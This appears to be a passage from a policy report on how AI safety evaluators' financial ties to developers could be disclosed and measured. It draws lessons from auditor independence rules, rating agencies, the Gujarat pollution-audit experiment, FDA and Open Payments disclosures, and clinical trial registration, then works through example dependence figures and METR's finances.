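A simple version of the calculation makes this clearer. Let *q* be the auditor's expected future profit from the client and *R* its expected future profit from everyone else. Suppose that refusing to yield would certainly lose the client. If the auditor yields, there is a probability *p* that the truth comes out, and it then loses a share *s* of its other profit. Leaving aside any fines, and what exposure would cost it with this client, yielding pays when

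*q* > *p* × *s* × *R*.

Suppose the chance of exposure is 10% and exposure would cost the auditor half its other profit. An auditor with 100 equally profitable clients has *R* = 99*q*, so yielding has an expected cost of 4.95*q*, well above the *q* it would save. An auditor with four such clients has *R* = 3*q* and an expected cost of 0.15*q*, so it has a strong reason to yield even if its staff are just as honest.

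In a companion article, *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation* (1981), DeAngelo argued that a very cheap first audit does not itself compromise the auditor. The auditor has already lost that money by the time a dispute arises, and only the profit it still expects to earn gives the client leverage. So an AI evaluator that works for free could still depend on a developer if it hoped for paid work later, even though a fee disclosure would show no income from that developer.

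Andersen is a hard case for the theory. It had more than 2,000 public companies as clients, and the $52 million Enron paid it was less than 1% of its worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so it should have stood firm against Enron. One explanation is that the partners who handled Enron made the decisions, and the account mattered far more to them and to the Houston office than to Andersen as a whole. They may also have thought they were unlikely to be found out.

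The penalty for yielding can also come too late to deter anyone. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl notes that Andersen's customers did abandon it, but that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few remain. He adds that FTX's accountants were fined just $745,000. If auditors expect to survive a scandal, the share *s* in the calculation is small, and having many clients offers less protection.

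### Fee-share thresholds

Rule 2-01 sets no numerical limit on the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client. Such limits do apply to auditors of listed companies and certain other important bodies, such as banks, under the international code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, EU Regulation 537/2014 and the Ethical Standard of the UK's Financial Reporting Council.

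| Rules | Share of the auditor's total fees from one client | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| International code | Over 15% for two consecutive years | An outside accountant reviews the audit before the firm signs its opinion, and the public learns that the client exceeds the threshold; the firm must normally resign after five years |
| EU regulation | Over 15% in each of the last three years | The auditor tells the client's audit committee, which considers an outside review; if the share stays above 15%, the committee may extend the audit by at most two years |
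| UK standard | Expected to exceed 10% regularly | The firm may not act as auditor; between 5% and 10%, it must tell the people who oversee the client's management |

These limits are a version of DeAngelo's ratio that an accountant can calculate, using fees instead of profits because nobody outside the firm knows its profits. The UK standard also addresses the problem of the Houston office by applying the 10% limit to one part of the firm when a partner's pay depends on that part's profits. Under a 2024 revision, fees from separate companies with the same controlling owner are added together, which is a simple form of look-through.

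The EU also caps an auditor's fees for most permitted non-audit services at 70% of the client's average audit fee over the previous three years. The $27 million Enron paid for work classed as non-audit would have been well over that cap if its audit fees had stayed near $25 million, unless much of the work was in fact part of the audit. Each auditor must also give its regulator a yearly list of its important clients by revenue, which is not made public.

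### Rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors use the ratings, but the borrower usually pays for them and can often choose among agencies. The SEC registers the main agencies as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. Each files a Form NRSRO, which is partly public and partly confidential.

The agency must publish Exhibits 1 to 9, which cover its methods, the performance of its past ratings, its ownership structure, its code of ethics, the types of conflicts of interest it faces and how it manages them, its analysts' qualifications, and its compliance officer. Exhibits 10 to 13, which only the SEC normally sees, contain its largest customers by revenue, audited accounts, a breakdown of revenue, and analysts' pay. After registration, the agency sends the SEC the same kinds of financial information in confidential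 annual reports.

Investors can learn that a rating agency has a conflict of interest because issuers pay it, but not which issuers pay it most. Without the names and amounts, knowing about the conflict does little to help them judge a particular rating. A separate SEC rule partly compensates by forbidding an agency to rate debt for anyone who provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. The SEC can enforce that limit without publishing the customer list, but outsiders cannot check that it does.

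The EU requires more public disclosure. Under Regulation 1060/2009, a rating agency must publicly name every rated entity or "related third party" that provides more than 5% of its annual revenue. Including third parties matters because banks that packaged loans into securities usually set up a new legal entity for each deal. A list of only those entities would have shown hundreds of small customers without identifying the few banks behind them.

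Even a big bank may provide less than 5% of a very large agency's revenue, so the EU list can be empty while one department depends heavily on that bank. The UK's approach of looking at parts of an audit firm would probably work better here.

### Evidence on fees and audit quality

The first fee tables let researchers test whether auditors who sell other services are more lenient. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, collected data from 3,074 proxy statements filed in the first half of 2001. They looked for signs that managers had adjusted reported profits, such as profits that only just met analysts' forecasts and unusually large accruals. Accruals are the parts of profit that rest on accounting estimates because no cash has yet changed hands.

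Both signs were more common where the auditor earned more from other services. Share prices also fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees, which suggests that some investors learned something from the tables. Only this price result in the study is about disclosure. The other results are about the fees themselves, and they cannot show that the fees caused the bad accounting, because companies chose how much extra work to buy.

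Other researchers soon disputed the result. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) used a similar sample but controlled for the effect of a company's performance on its accruals. It found no systematic evidence that auditors had compromised their independence. *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals* (Chung and Kallapur, 2003) tested DeAngelo's argument more directly by dividing each client's fees by the auditor's US revenue and by an estimate of the local office's revenue. Neither ratio was significantly linked to unusual accruals among 1,871 companies.

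Two more studies used outcomes that are easier to interpret. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined 1,158 financially distressed companies and found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less willing to warn that the client might fail. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts. Corrections were less common when companies paid their auditors more for tax services, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work. Higher fees for some other services were associated with more corrections.

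Overall, this research is weak evidence that non-audit fees corrupted the typical audit, though it doesn't rule out serious harm in a few cases like Enron. Few outsiders could have done the research without the fee tables. An AI disclosure mandate might be worth having because it would let outsiders do similar research, even if nobody yet knows which ties matter most.

### Evidence on who chooses and pays

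Ratings before the 2008 crash provide stronger evidence of leniency. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt cut into slices of different risk. A leading agency's model calculated how large the safest slice, rated AAA, could be. The agency often allowed a larger slice, especially where the model's figure was small. The deals that exceeded the model's figure most were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, about 91% of the AAA ratings met only the agency's standard for the next grade down.

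This study tested neither disclosure nor a change of payer. It shows that the agency's judgement favoured issuers, but overconfidence about a booming market could also explain this. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) could better separate the effect of issuer payment from overconfidence. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The rise occurred among bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

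The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

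1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a random selection of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

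Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the false readings. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show which one helped most. It also did not test disclosure. A public list of who paid each auditor would have shown only that the factory did, which everyone knew.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare audits in nine industries and likewise expect auditors to be lenient when the company they audit chooses them, because they want to be hired again. They recommend that government bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI tests and leave audits of governance and security mainly to private firms under public oversight. The study describes existing systems without measuring how well each works, so it supports the lesson from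 Gujarat less firmly than another experiment would.

Few financial regulators have tried anything like Gujarat's system. After the 2008 crash, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate complex securities, but the final law only asked the SEC to study the idea. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition between AI auditors that is supposed to improve their methods. The objection has some merit in a young field. But competition for clients also rewards leniency, and grants or prizes could fund better methods without letting developers choose their auditors.

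### Where the comparison with AI fails

The fee table can separate audit fees from other fees because financial auditors have settled standards for what an audit involves. AI evaluators have no such standards. If a developer pays an outside group to attack its model before release, the work may be part of a safety audit or product testing that makes the model easier to sell. Two developers could put the same kind of payment in different columns, so readers couldn't reliably compare their disclosures.

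AI auditing also has no established profession to enforce the rules. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, point out that the Illinois Act creates no board to discipline bad auditors. They add that many specialist labs have research relationships with developers and that the Act forbids these. This overstates the Act, which never says that joint research is a financial interest. But they are right that an AI auditor has less to lose professionally than an accountant.

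The fee-share thresholds are difficult to apply to AI evaluators because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator whose only income was equal fees from the six companies that signed the White House accord would receive 16.7% of its income from each, above every limit in the table. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and ten to bring each down to the UK's 10%. Copying the thresholds unchanged would disqualify evaluators that had spread their income as widely as the market permits.

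Even in the large audit market, independence rules can limit a company's choice of auditor. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that one company's audit committee complained that the rules had left the company with no choice. The SEC is now reviewing the rules, although its chief accountant denies that it wants to weaken them. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), any formal proposal will come in 2027 at the earliest.

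DeAngelo's argument also depends on somebody punishing bad audits. Andersen's clients left because an Andersen signature no longer reassured investors, whose own money was at stake. AI customers may care much less about a bad evaluation, because many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not customers. Other developers might even prefer an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. In that case, having more clients would make the evaluator less dependent on any one developer but not much more willing to criticise developers.

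Gujarat's repeat measurements might be easier to adapt than its payment system, which depended on a regulator with the power to assign auditors. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of the first one's tests on the same model, if the developer kept that version and let both evaluators use it. This would work well for a test with a numerical score but less well for an opinion on whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, since two honest and capable evaluators could disagree about the same evidence.

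## How medicine discloses payments and changes to trials

Financial disclosure rules mostly cover who pays whom. Medicine records payments too, but it also keeps a dated public record of what researchers promised to measure, made before they knew their results. Its payment records could be a model for disclosing ties between AI developers and evaluators, and its trial records could help outsiders tell whether a developer has quietly changed its safety commitments.

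In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company that pays for a clinical trial is called its sponsor, and the doctors it hires to treat patients and record the results are called clinical investigators. An investigator who owns shares in the sponsor could profit if the drug appears to work.

### What investigators tell the FDA

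Since 1999, companies seeking approval have had to tell the FDA about their investigators' finances. Under the rules in eCFR's *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998), the company lists every investigator in the studies it relies on and says which ones are its employees. For the rest, it must report:

- pay that could be higher if the study gives a favourable result;
- a patent, licence or other property interest in the product;
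- more than $50,000 of shares in a listed sponsor, or a stake of any size in a sponsor whose shares have no public price;
- other payments from the sponsor above $25,000, such as grants, equipment or consulting fees, beyond the cost of running trials.

The holdings of spouses and dependent children also count. The share and payment rules apply during the study and for a year afterwards, so they cover some rewards that arrive after the work ends. The rule on private companies would suit AI evaluation well. The value of options in an unlisted developer is uncertain, so a dollar threshold would tempt people to choose a valuation that falls below it.

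The company signs Form 3454 for investigators with none of these ties, and files Form 3455 for each of the others, describing the tie and any steps it took to limit bias. If a tie looks serious, the FDA can audit the data, ask for another study or disregard the results. It can also refuse to accept an application that lacks the forms. The forms go only to the FDA, and the rules do not require anyone to publish them.

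The paperwork takes little time. In 2025, the FDA estimated 712 certifications a year at one hour each and 71 disclosures at five hours each, not counting the time companies spend keeping records.

### What the inspector general found

A decade after the rules began, the Office of Inspector General at the health department (HHS) assessed how well they worked. Its report, *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Investigators' Financial Information* (2009), examined all 118 marketing applications that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2007. Only 206 of the 29,691 investigators listed on the forms, or 0.7%, had disclosed a financial tie. By contrast, earlier research cited in the report found that 23 to 28% of academic researchers had financial interests in medical companies. The comparison is rough, because many investigators are ordinary practising doctors and the FDA's thresholds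 exclude small ties.

The missing paperwork is stronger evidence of a problem. About 42% of the applications lacked financial information. A company that tries and fails to get an investigator's financial details may report that instead, and companies had used this exemption for 1,123 investigators, more than five times the number who disclosed anything. The FDA was also unlikely to notice if a company left out an investigator, because it could produce a complete list of investigators for only 7% of the applications. In one 2006 case, inspectors found that a sponsor had failed to disclose the interests of five investigators.

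It is also unclear whether FDA staff read everything they received. They left no record of having considered the finances for 31% of applications. Drug reviewers, who had a template that prompted them to discuss the subject, did so in writing 95% of the time, compared with 28% for device reviewers, who had no template. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a prompt is easy to add.

The information also reaches the FDA too late for an investigator to be replaced. Companies must collect it before a trial begins, but they send it to the FDA only when they apply for approval. The HHS Office of Inspector General advised the FDA to ask for it earlier. The FDA refused, partly because many trials never lead to an application, and the office still listed the recommendation as unimplemented in August 2026. Illinois's AI law has the same flaw, since an auditor's conflicts need only appear in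 the finished report.

### Open Payments

Open Payments is a public database of what drug and device companies give to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals. Congress created it in 2010, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency, runs it. Its reporting thresholds are far lower than the FDA's. According to CMS's *Data Collection*, companies must report any payment of $13.82 or more in 2026, and smaller ones too once a recipient's total for the year exceeds $138.13. The 2025 data contain 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion, and PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* puts research payments at $9.5 billion of that total.

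Only the companies report. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) describes the yearly cycle:

1. Companies record payments from January to December and submit them by the end of March.
2. Recipients have from 1 April to 15 May to review their records and dispute any they think are wrong.
3. Companies have another 15 days to make corrections.
4. CMS publishes the data by 30 June.

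The review lets doctors check each record, but it is better at catching false entries than omissions, because doctors have much more reason to object to a payment that never happened than to point out one that the company forgot.

Journals provide a further check by asking authors to declare their interests. In 2018 reporters from ProPublica and The New York Times compared companies' payment reports with the declarations in articles by José Baselga, the chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital. They didn't need a leak because the reports and articles were public. Companies had reported paying him nearly $3.5 million since August 2013, but he had left his industry ties out of dozens of articles. He resigned within days.

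The same method would work for AI if developers and evaluators both reported the payments between them. A regulator could match the two sets of figures automatically, but would miss any payment that both sides left out.

The database also tracks changes to its records. CMS's *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026) explains that each record has a label, such as "new", "changed" or "unchanged", and that a separate file lists records that companies deleted after publication. That file gives only an identification number and the type of payment, so readers need a copy of the earlier data to see what else the deleted records contained. Companies may also ask to delay publication of research payments connected with new products. AI developers would surely want a similar exception.

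CMS rarely penalizes companies. In fiscal year 2025 it contacted 1,211 companies about compliance, sent nine warning letters, completed four audits and imposed no penalties. Its routine outreach led companies to correct or update 2,170 records, a tiny fraction of the database. Either the reports are already very accurate or these checks find few of the errors.

Most patients have not noticed the database, which was partly meant to help them. *Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments* (Pham-Kanter, Mello and colleagues, 2017), a national survey, found that 65% of the respondents it could match to a doctor had recently seen one who took industry money. Only 5% of respondents knew whether their own doctor did. The Baselga story suggests that disclosure works mainly through a few people with the time and skill to search the data.

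### Why payment records are not enough

Knowing who paid for a trial helps predict its result. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 earlier papers on the question in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research. They found that trials with industry sponsors were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The industry-sponsored trials looked no worse on standard measures of quality, and they were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment.

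Companies may pick more promising drugs to test, but they can also tilt a well-run trial by comparing the drug with a weak alternative or by choosing what to report. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one outcome looks significant. Researchers who publish only that outcome can make a useless drug look effective without inventing any data. An AI evaluator that ran ten tests and reported only the most reassuring one would mislead readers in the same way.

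Trial registration is meant to prevent this. Before or soon after a trial starts, researchers enter its primary outcome, the main result they will judge the treatment by, in a public registry. The main American registry is ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers can edit an entry later, but the registry keeps every dated version and lets readers compare any two. Section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 also requires them to post results for most trials after the earliest phase. Results are generally due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers finish collecting data on the primary outcome, and must cover the primary and secondary outcomes and any harms (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*).

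### A trial that changed its main outcome

The American government's first large trial of remdesivir, an antiviral drug for Covid-19, shows how the edit history works. In February 2020 the trial's registry entry listed the primary outcome as patients' condition on day 15, on a scale from recovery to death. On 16 April the researchers changed this to the time patients took to recover. On 29 April the government announced that remdesivir shortened recovery.

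A reader who compared the two versions could see what the researchers had changed, and that they had changed it 13 days before announcing a success. Critics pointed out that this looked bad. But the registry did not show who had proposed the change or whether those people had already seen any results.

*Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* (Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues, 2020) reports that statisticians who did not know which patients had received the drug proposed changing the trial's main outcome on 22 March, when 72 patients had enrolled. They had learned from outside the trial that the illness could last longer than expected, so day 15 might be too early to judge the drug's effect. The researchers made the change final on 2 April, before any interim results were available. The paper also reports the original outcome, and patients who received remdesivir did better on that measure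 too.

The change therefore seems to have been honest, though readers have to trust the researchers' account of what the statisticians knew. As this case shows, the date of an edit can differ from the date of the decision. Critics would have had immediate answers to most of their questions if the registry had required both dates, the reason for the change and the information available at the time. A change record for AI safety commitments would need the same details.

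### Evidence on registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their primary outcome in advance.

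Registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary heart care improved over the same decades, which left less for new treatments to improve, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Still, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, researchers could have presented those measures as the main result.

Registering a trial's outcomes does not ensure that researchers report them as planned, however. The COMPare project at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks in 2015 against the researchers' original plans. *COMPare: a prospective cohort study correcting and monitoring 58 misreported trials in real time* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reported that 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. On average,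 each paper correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

Some editors objected that registry entries are often too brief or out of date to show what researchers planned. They had a point, although COMPare used the full trial plan where it could find one from before the trial began. Either way, some of the most careful journals in medicine had not routinely made a comparison that a small outside team could make from public documents.

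### Late results and missing fines

Deadlines are easier to check than outcomes. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and by the deadline for 41%. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because companies have staff dedicated to compliance.

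A more recent figure suggests only a modest improvement. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them, and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the agency did not say which years or products its figure covers, so it may not be comparable with the 2020 study.

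The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but as of April 2026 the FDA had never collected one, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, counted 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2013. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed no fines in July. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that two more companies received noncompliance letters in October.

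The FDA's threats of fines seem to work when it makes them. The first company to get a formal notice, Acceleron, had published its results in a journal in 2019 but added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened it with fines in 2021. When campaigners petitioned the agency to be tougher, it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

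Outsiders have done some of the FDA's monitoring instead. Because the law sets a deadline for reporting results and the registry shows when each trial finished, anyone can work out which results are late. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* does this for every trial the law covers and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. A duty to publish AI evaluation results "promptly", with no fixed deadline, would make such a tracker impossible.

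### When disclosure backfires

All this assumes that disclosure does no harm. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested that assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They paid students to guess the value of coins in a jar, with more money for more accurate guesses. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance, while advisers examined it closely and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and only some of their guessers knew this.

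| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When the conflict was disclosed, advisers raised their advice by another $4.00. Guessers discounted it by only $2.67 more than the uninformed guessers did, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the scepticism they expected, and may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

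These advisers could not refuse the conflict, but many real advisers can. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who knew that their guessers would be told of any conflict mostly avoided having one, and their advice was less biased as a result. Evaluators are more like these advisers, because they can turn down a developer's money or ask staff to sell their shares. Evaluators also have reputations to protect, unlike students advising strangers in a laboratory.

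Who discloses a conflict also matters. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when they learned of the conflict from someone else or could decide in private. This is an argument for listing evaluators' conflicts in a public register rather than having evaluators disclose them in meetings with officials.

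Expert readers also have trouble using disclosures. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), a randomised trial covering 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal, found that reviewers who saw authors' conflicts gave almost the same ratings as reviewers who did not. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) found that doctors were much less willing to prescribe a hypothetical drug if industry had funded its trial, and that they marked down rigorous trials as much as weak ones. Readers of an AI evaluation would need details of its methods alongside the list of ties, or they might dismiss good work along with bad.

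### What carries over to AI

Medicine's experience suggests that a disclosure record is useful when it is complete, dated, searchable and enforced. To check that it is complete, a regulator needs a full list of who should appear in it, which the FDA lacked. The record should show when decisions were made as well as when entries were edited. It should use the same names and identification numbers throughout, so that outsiders can match one side's report with the other's. Enforcement has been the weakest part in medicine, and AI regulators will have fewer means of enforcement.

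The FDA can refuse to consider a drug application that lacks the required financial forms, and the company then can't sell the drug. No American law requires an AI developer to get approval before it releases a model. Illinois comes closest, because developers must file ownership information to operate there, but the penalty is small and no official has to judge whether the model is safe. For most other missing documents, a regulator could do little except fine the developer after the release.

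Private organizations can also require disclosure. In 2005, two years before Congress passed section 801, a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in about five months. AI developers do not need a journal's approval to sell their products, but large customers, insurers and government buyers could make similar demands of them.

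Medicine's reporting schedule is harder to apply to AI because models change so quickly. A drug on sale is the same molecule that researchers tested, so trial results are still useful a year later. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that year, so an evaluation published on medicine's schedule could describe a system that nobody uses any more.

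## Evaluators' income: measuring dependence on a developer

Evaluators' finances change more slowly than the models they test, so a yearly filing could keep the financial information current. The filing would have to cover an evaluator's whole income, because a $3 million fee from a developer is 60% of income for an organisation that takes in $5 million a year but 6% for one that takes in $50 million.

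### What an evaluator would have to publish

Anyone who wanted to measure an evaluator's dependence on a developer would need five sets of figures:

- income from each payer for at least the last three years, counting a developer's subsidiaries and its foundation as part of the developer;
- the type of each payment, such as an evaluation fee, a product sale, a restricted grant, an unrestricted gift or an investment;
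- in-kind support, such as free computing credits, with the quantity and the method of valuing it;
- unpaid invoices and pledges at the end of the year, with the dates when the money is due and any conditions;
- every donor or investor above a set share of income, say 5%, with its stakes in frontier developers.

A single year's income can be misleading because American nonprofits generally book an unconditional pledge in full when the donor makes it, even if the cash arrives over several years. Suppose an evaluator earns $3 million a year from a developer and $3 million from other customers, and a foundation promises it $12 million over three years. The developer supplies 30% of the cash the evaluator receives each year, but 17% of its booked income in the first year and 50% in each of the next two. A rule that looked at consecutive years could therefore reach very different results under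 the two measures, so it should state whether it uses cash received or booked income.

Unpaid invoices and pledges matter because money that an evaluator still hopes to receive gives the payer leverage, as DeAngelo argued about auditors. If a developer owes $1.5 million to an evaluator that spends $9 million a year, the debt equals two months of the evaluator's spending, and the developer could strain the evaluator's finances just by paying late.

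Computing credits are the hardest item to value. They probably cost the developer much less than the list price, and the evaluator might never have bought that many. The simplest method is to multiply the evaluator's usage by the public price on the day. An unreleased model has no public price, so the filing could use the price of the developer's most expensive public model and say so. This would often overstate the value but would make evaluators' figures comparable.

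A filing should list credits that work only for testing the developer's own model separately from credits that the evaluator can spend on any research, and only the second kind should count towards dependence. An evaluator needs free access to a model to test it, and the European code of practice calls on developers to provide that access, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Testing credits would be of no use to the evaluator once the relationship ended, whereas credits for any research are much closer to money.

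Deciding who counts as part of a developer is also hard. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic, but none of them controls the developer it has invested in. An evaluator paid by all five companies therefore has fewer than five independent customers. A rule could leave these shareholders' payments out of the developer's figure but require a note of what they paid, perhaps using the same 5% threshold as Illinois's ownership filing.

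### Client concentration and look-through

Client concentration is the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer and its affiliates. For a developer A, it is

*C* = (*F* + *K*) ÷ *T*,

where *F* is the cash that A and its affiliates pay in a year, *K* is the value of their in-kind support, and *T* is the evaluator's total income, including in-kind support from everyone.

Look-through also counts money that reaches the evaluator from donors whose wealth depends on A. If donor *i* gives *D*ᵢ and holds a fraction *w*ᵢ of its wealth in A's shares, the look-through figure is

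*L* = *C* + Σ(*w*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ) ÷ *T*,

where Σ means adding up the results for all donors.

The evaluator in the table is invented. Its income is $10 million a year, including $4 million from a foundation whose donor holds most of their wealth in A's shares. It can use A's computing credits for any of its work.

| Source of income | Amount | Counted by fees | Counted with credits | Counted on full look-through |
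|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from Developer A | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Computing credits from Developer A | $1 million | – | $1 million | $1 million |
| Foundation | $4 million | – | – | Up to $4 million |
| Government | $2 million | – | – | – |
| **Dependence on A** | | **30%** | **40%** | **Up to 80%** |

The 80% is an upper limit because it assumes the donor owns nothing except shares in A. If those shares make up 75% of the donor's wealth, the look-through figure is 70%. If the donor also supplies only half of the foundation's money, and the foundation's other donors own no part of A, the figure falls to 55%. The 30% depends on counting the credits in total income. An evaluator that left them out of the total too would divide $3 million by $9 million and report 33%.

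### Which figure a rule should use

A rule with automatic consequences, such as a fee-share limit or a compulsory second review, should probably use the 40% figure, which includes credits as well as fees, because A could withdraw either. If the rule counted only fees, A and the evaluator could replace $1 million of fees with another $1 million of credits. That would reduce A's share from 30% to 20% without making the evaluator any less dependent on A.

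The 80% figure would be a poor trigger because it may greatly overstate A's influence. A's executives can't cancel the foundation's grant. The donor may have given the foundation the money years ago and have no say in how it is spent. A bad evaluation might barely move A's share price, and some donors fund evaluators because they want companies held to account, even at some cost to themselves.

Full look-through also has no natural stopping point. Most broad index funds hold Alphabet and Microsoft, so nearly every pension fund and endowment has a small stake in a developer. Even the government's $2 million comes partly from taxes that developers pay.

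In other cases the formula understates influence. A donor who has 10% of her wealth in A and sits on its board may have more power over an evaluator than one who has 90% in A and never speaks to the company. The percentage should therefore come with a note saying who chooses the foundation's grants and whether the donor works for A, advises it or sits on its board.

It seems best to publish the look-through figure as a range next to the direct figure, with no automatic penalty. The hypothetical evaluator would report "40% direct, up to 80% on look-through" and explain the difference. Readers who trust the foundation could disregard the higher number.

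Tracing takes work, some donors will refuse to say what they own, and donor privacy laws may limit what a mandate can demand. An evaluator could ask every donor above the threshold and list any that refused. The FDA's experience with missing financial details suggests that regulators would need to watch the number of refusals.

### METR

METR is an American charity, so part of its finances is public. Its 2024 tax return (Form 990), summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.64 million, of which 99.7% was contributions and none was fees for services. This is consistent with METR's statement in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments.

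The return alone does not show whether METR takes money from developers, because a developer's gift would also count as a contribution. Readers have to rely on METR's statement that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR does accept "significant free tokens" (free use of developers' models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It does not give their value in that disclosure.

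Under the Form 990 instructions, charities leave donated services out of revenue, so the $13.64 million probably excludes the tokens too. If one developer had given METR tokens worth $1.5 million for general use in 2024, that developer's client concentration would have been about 10%. If the tokens had been worth $5 million, it would have been 27%. Without a valuation of the tokens, outsiders cannot tell whether the true figure is closer to 1% or 30%.

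METR lists many of its donors but not how much each gave, and some of them have ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences and used to run Google, took part in the same round. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. These ties don't show that anyone has influenced METR's work. The donors may have since sold their shares or given METR very little, and readers would need to know the amounts given and current holdings to judge how significant each tie is.

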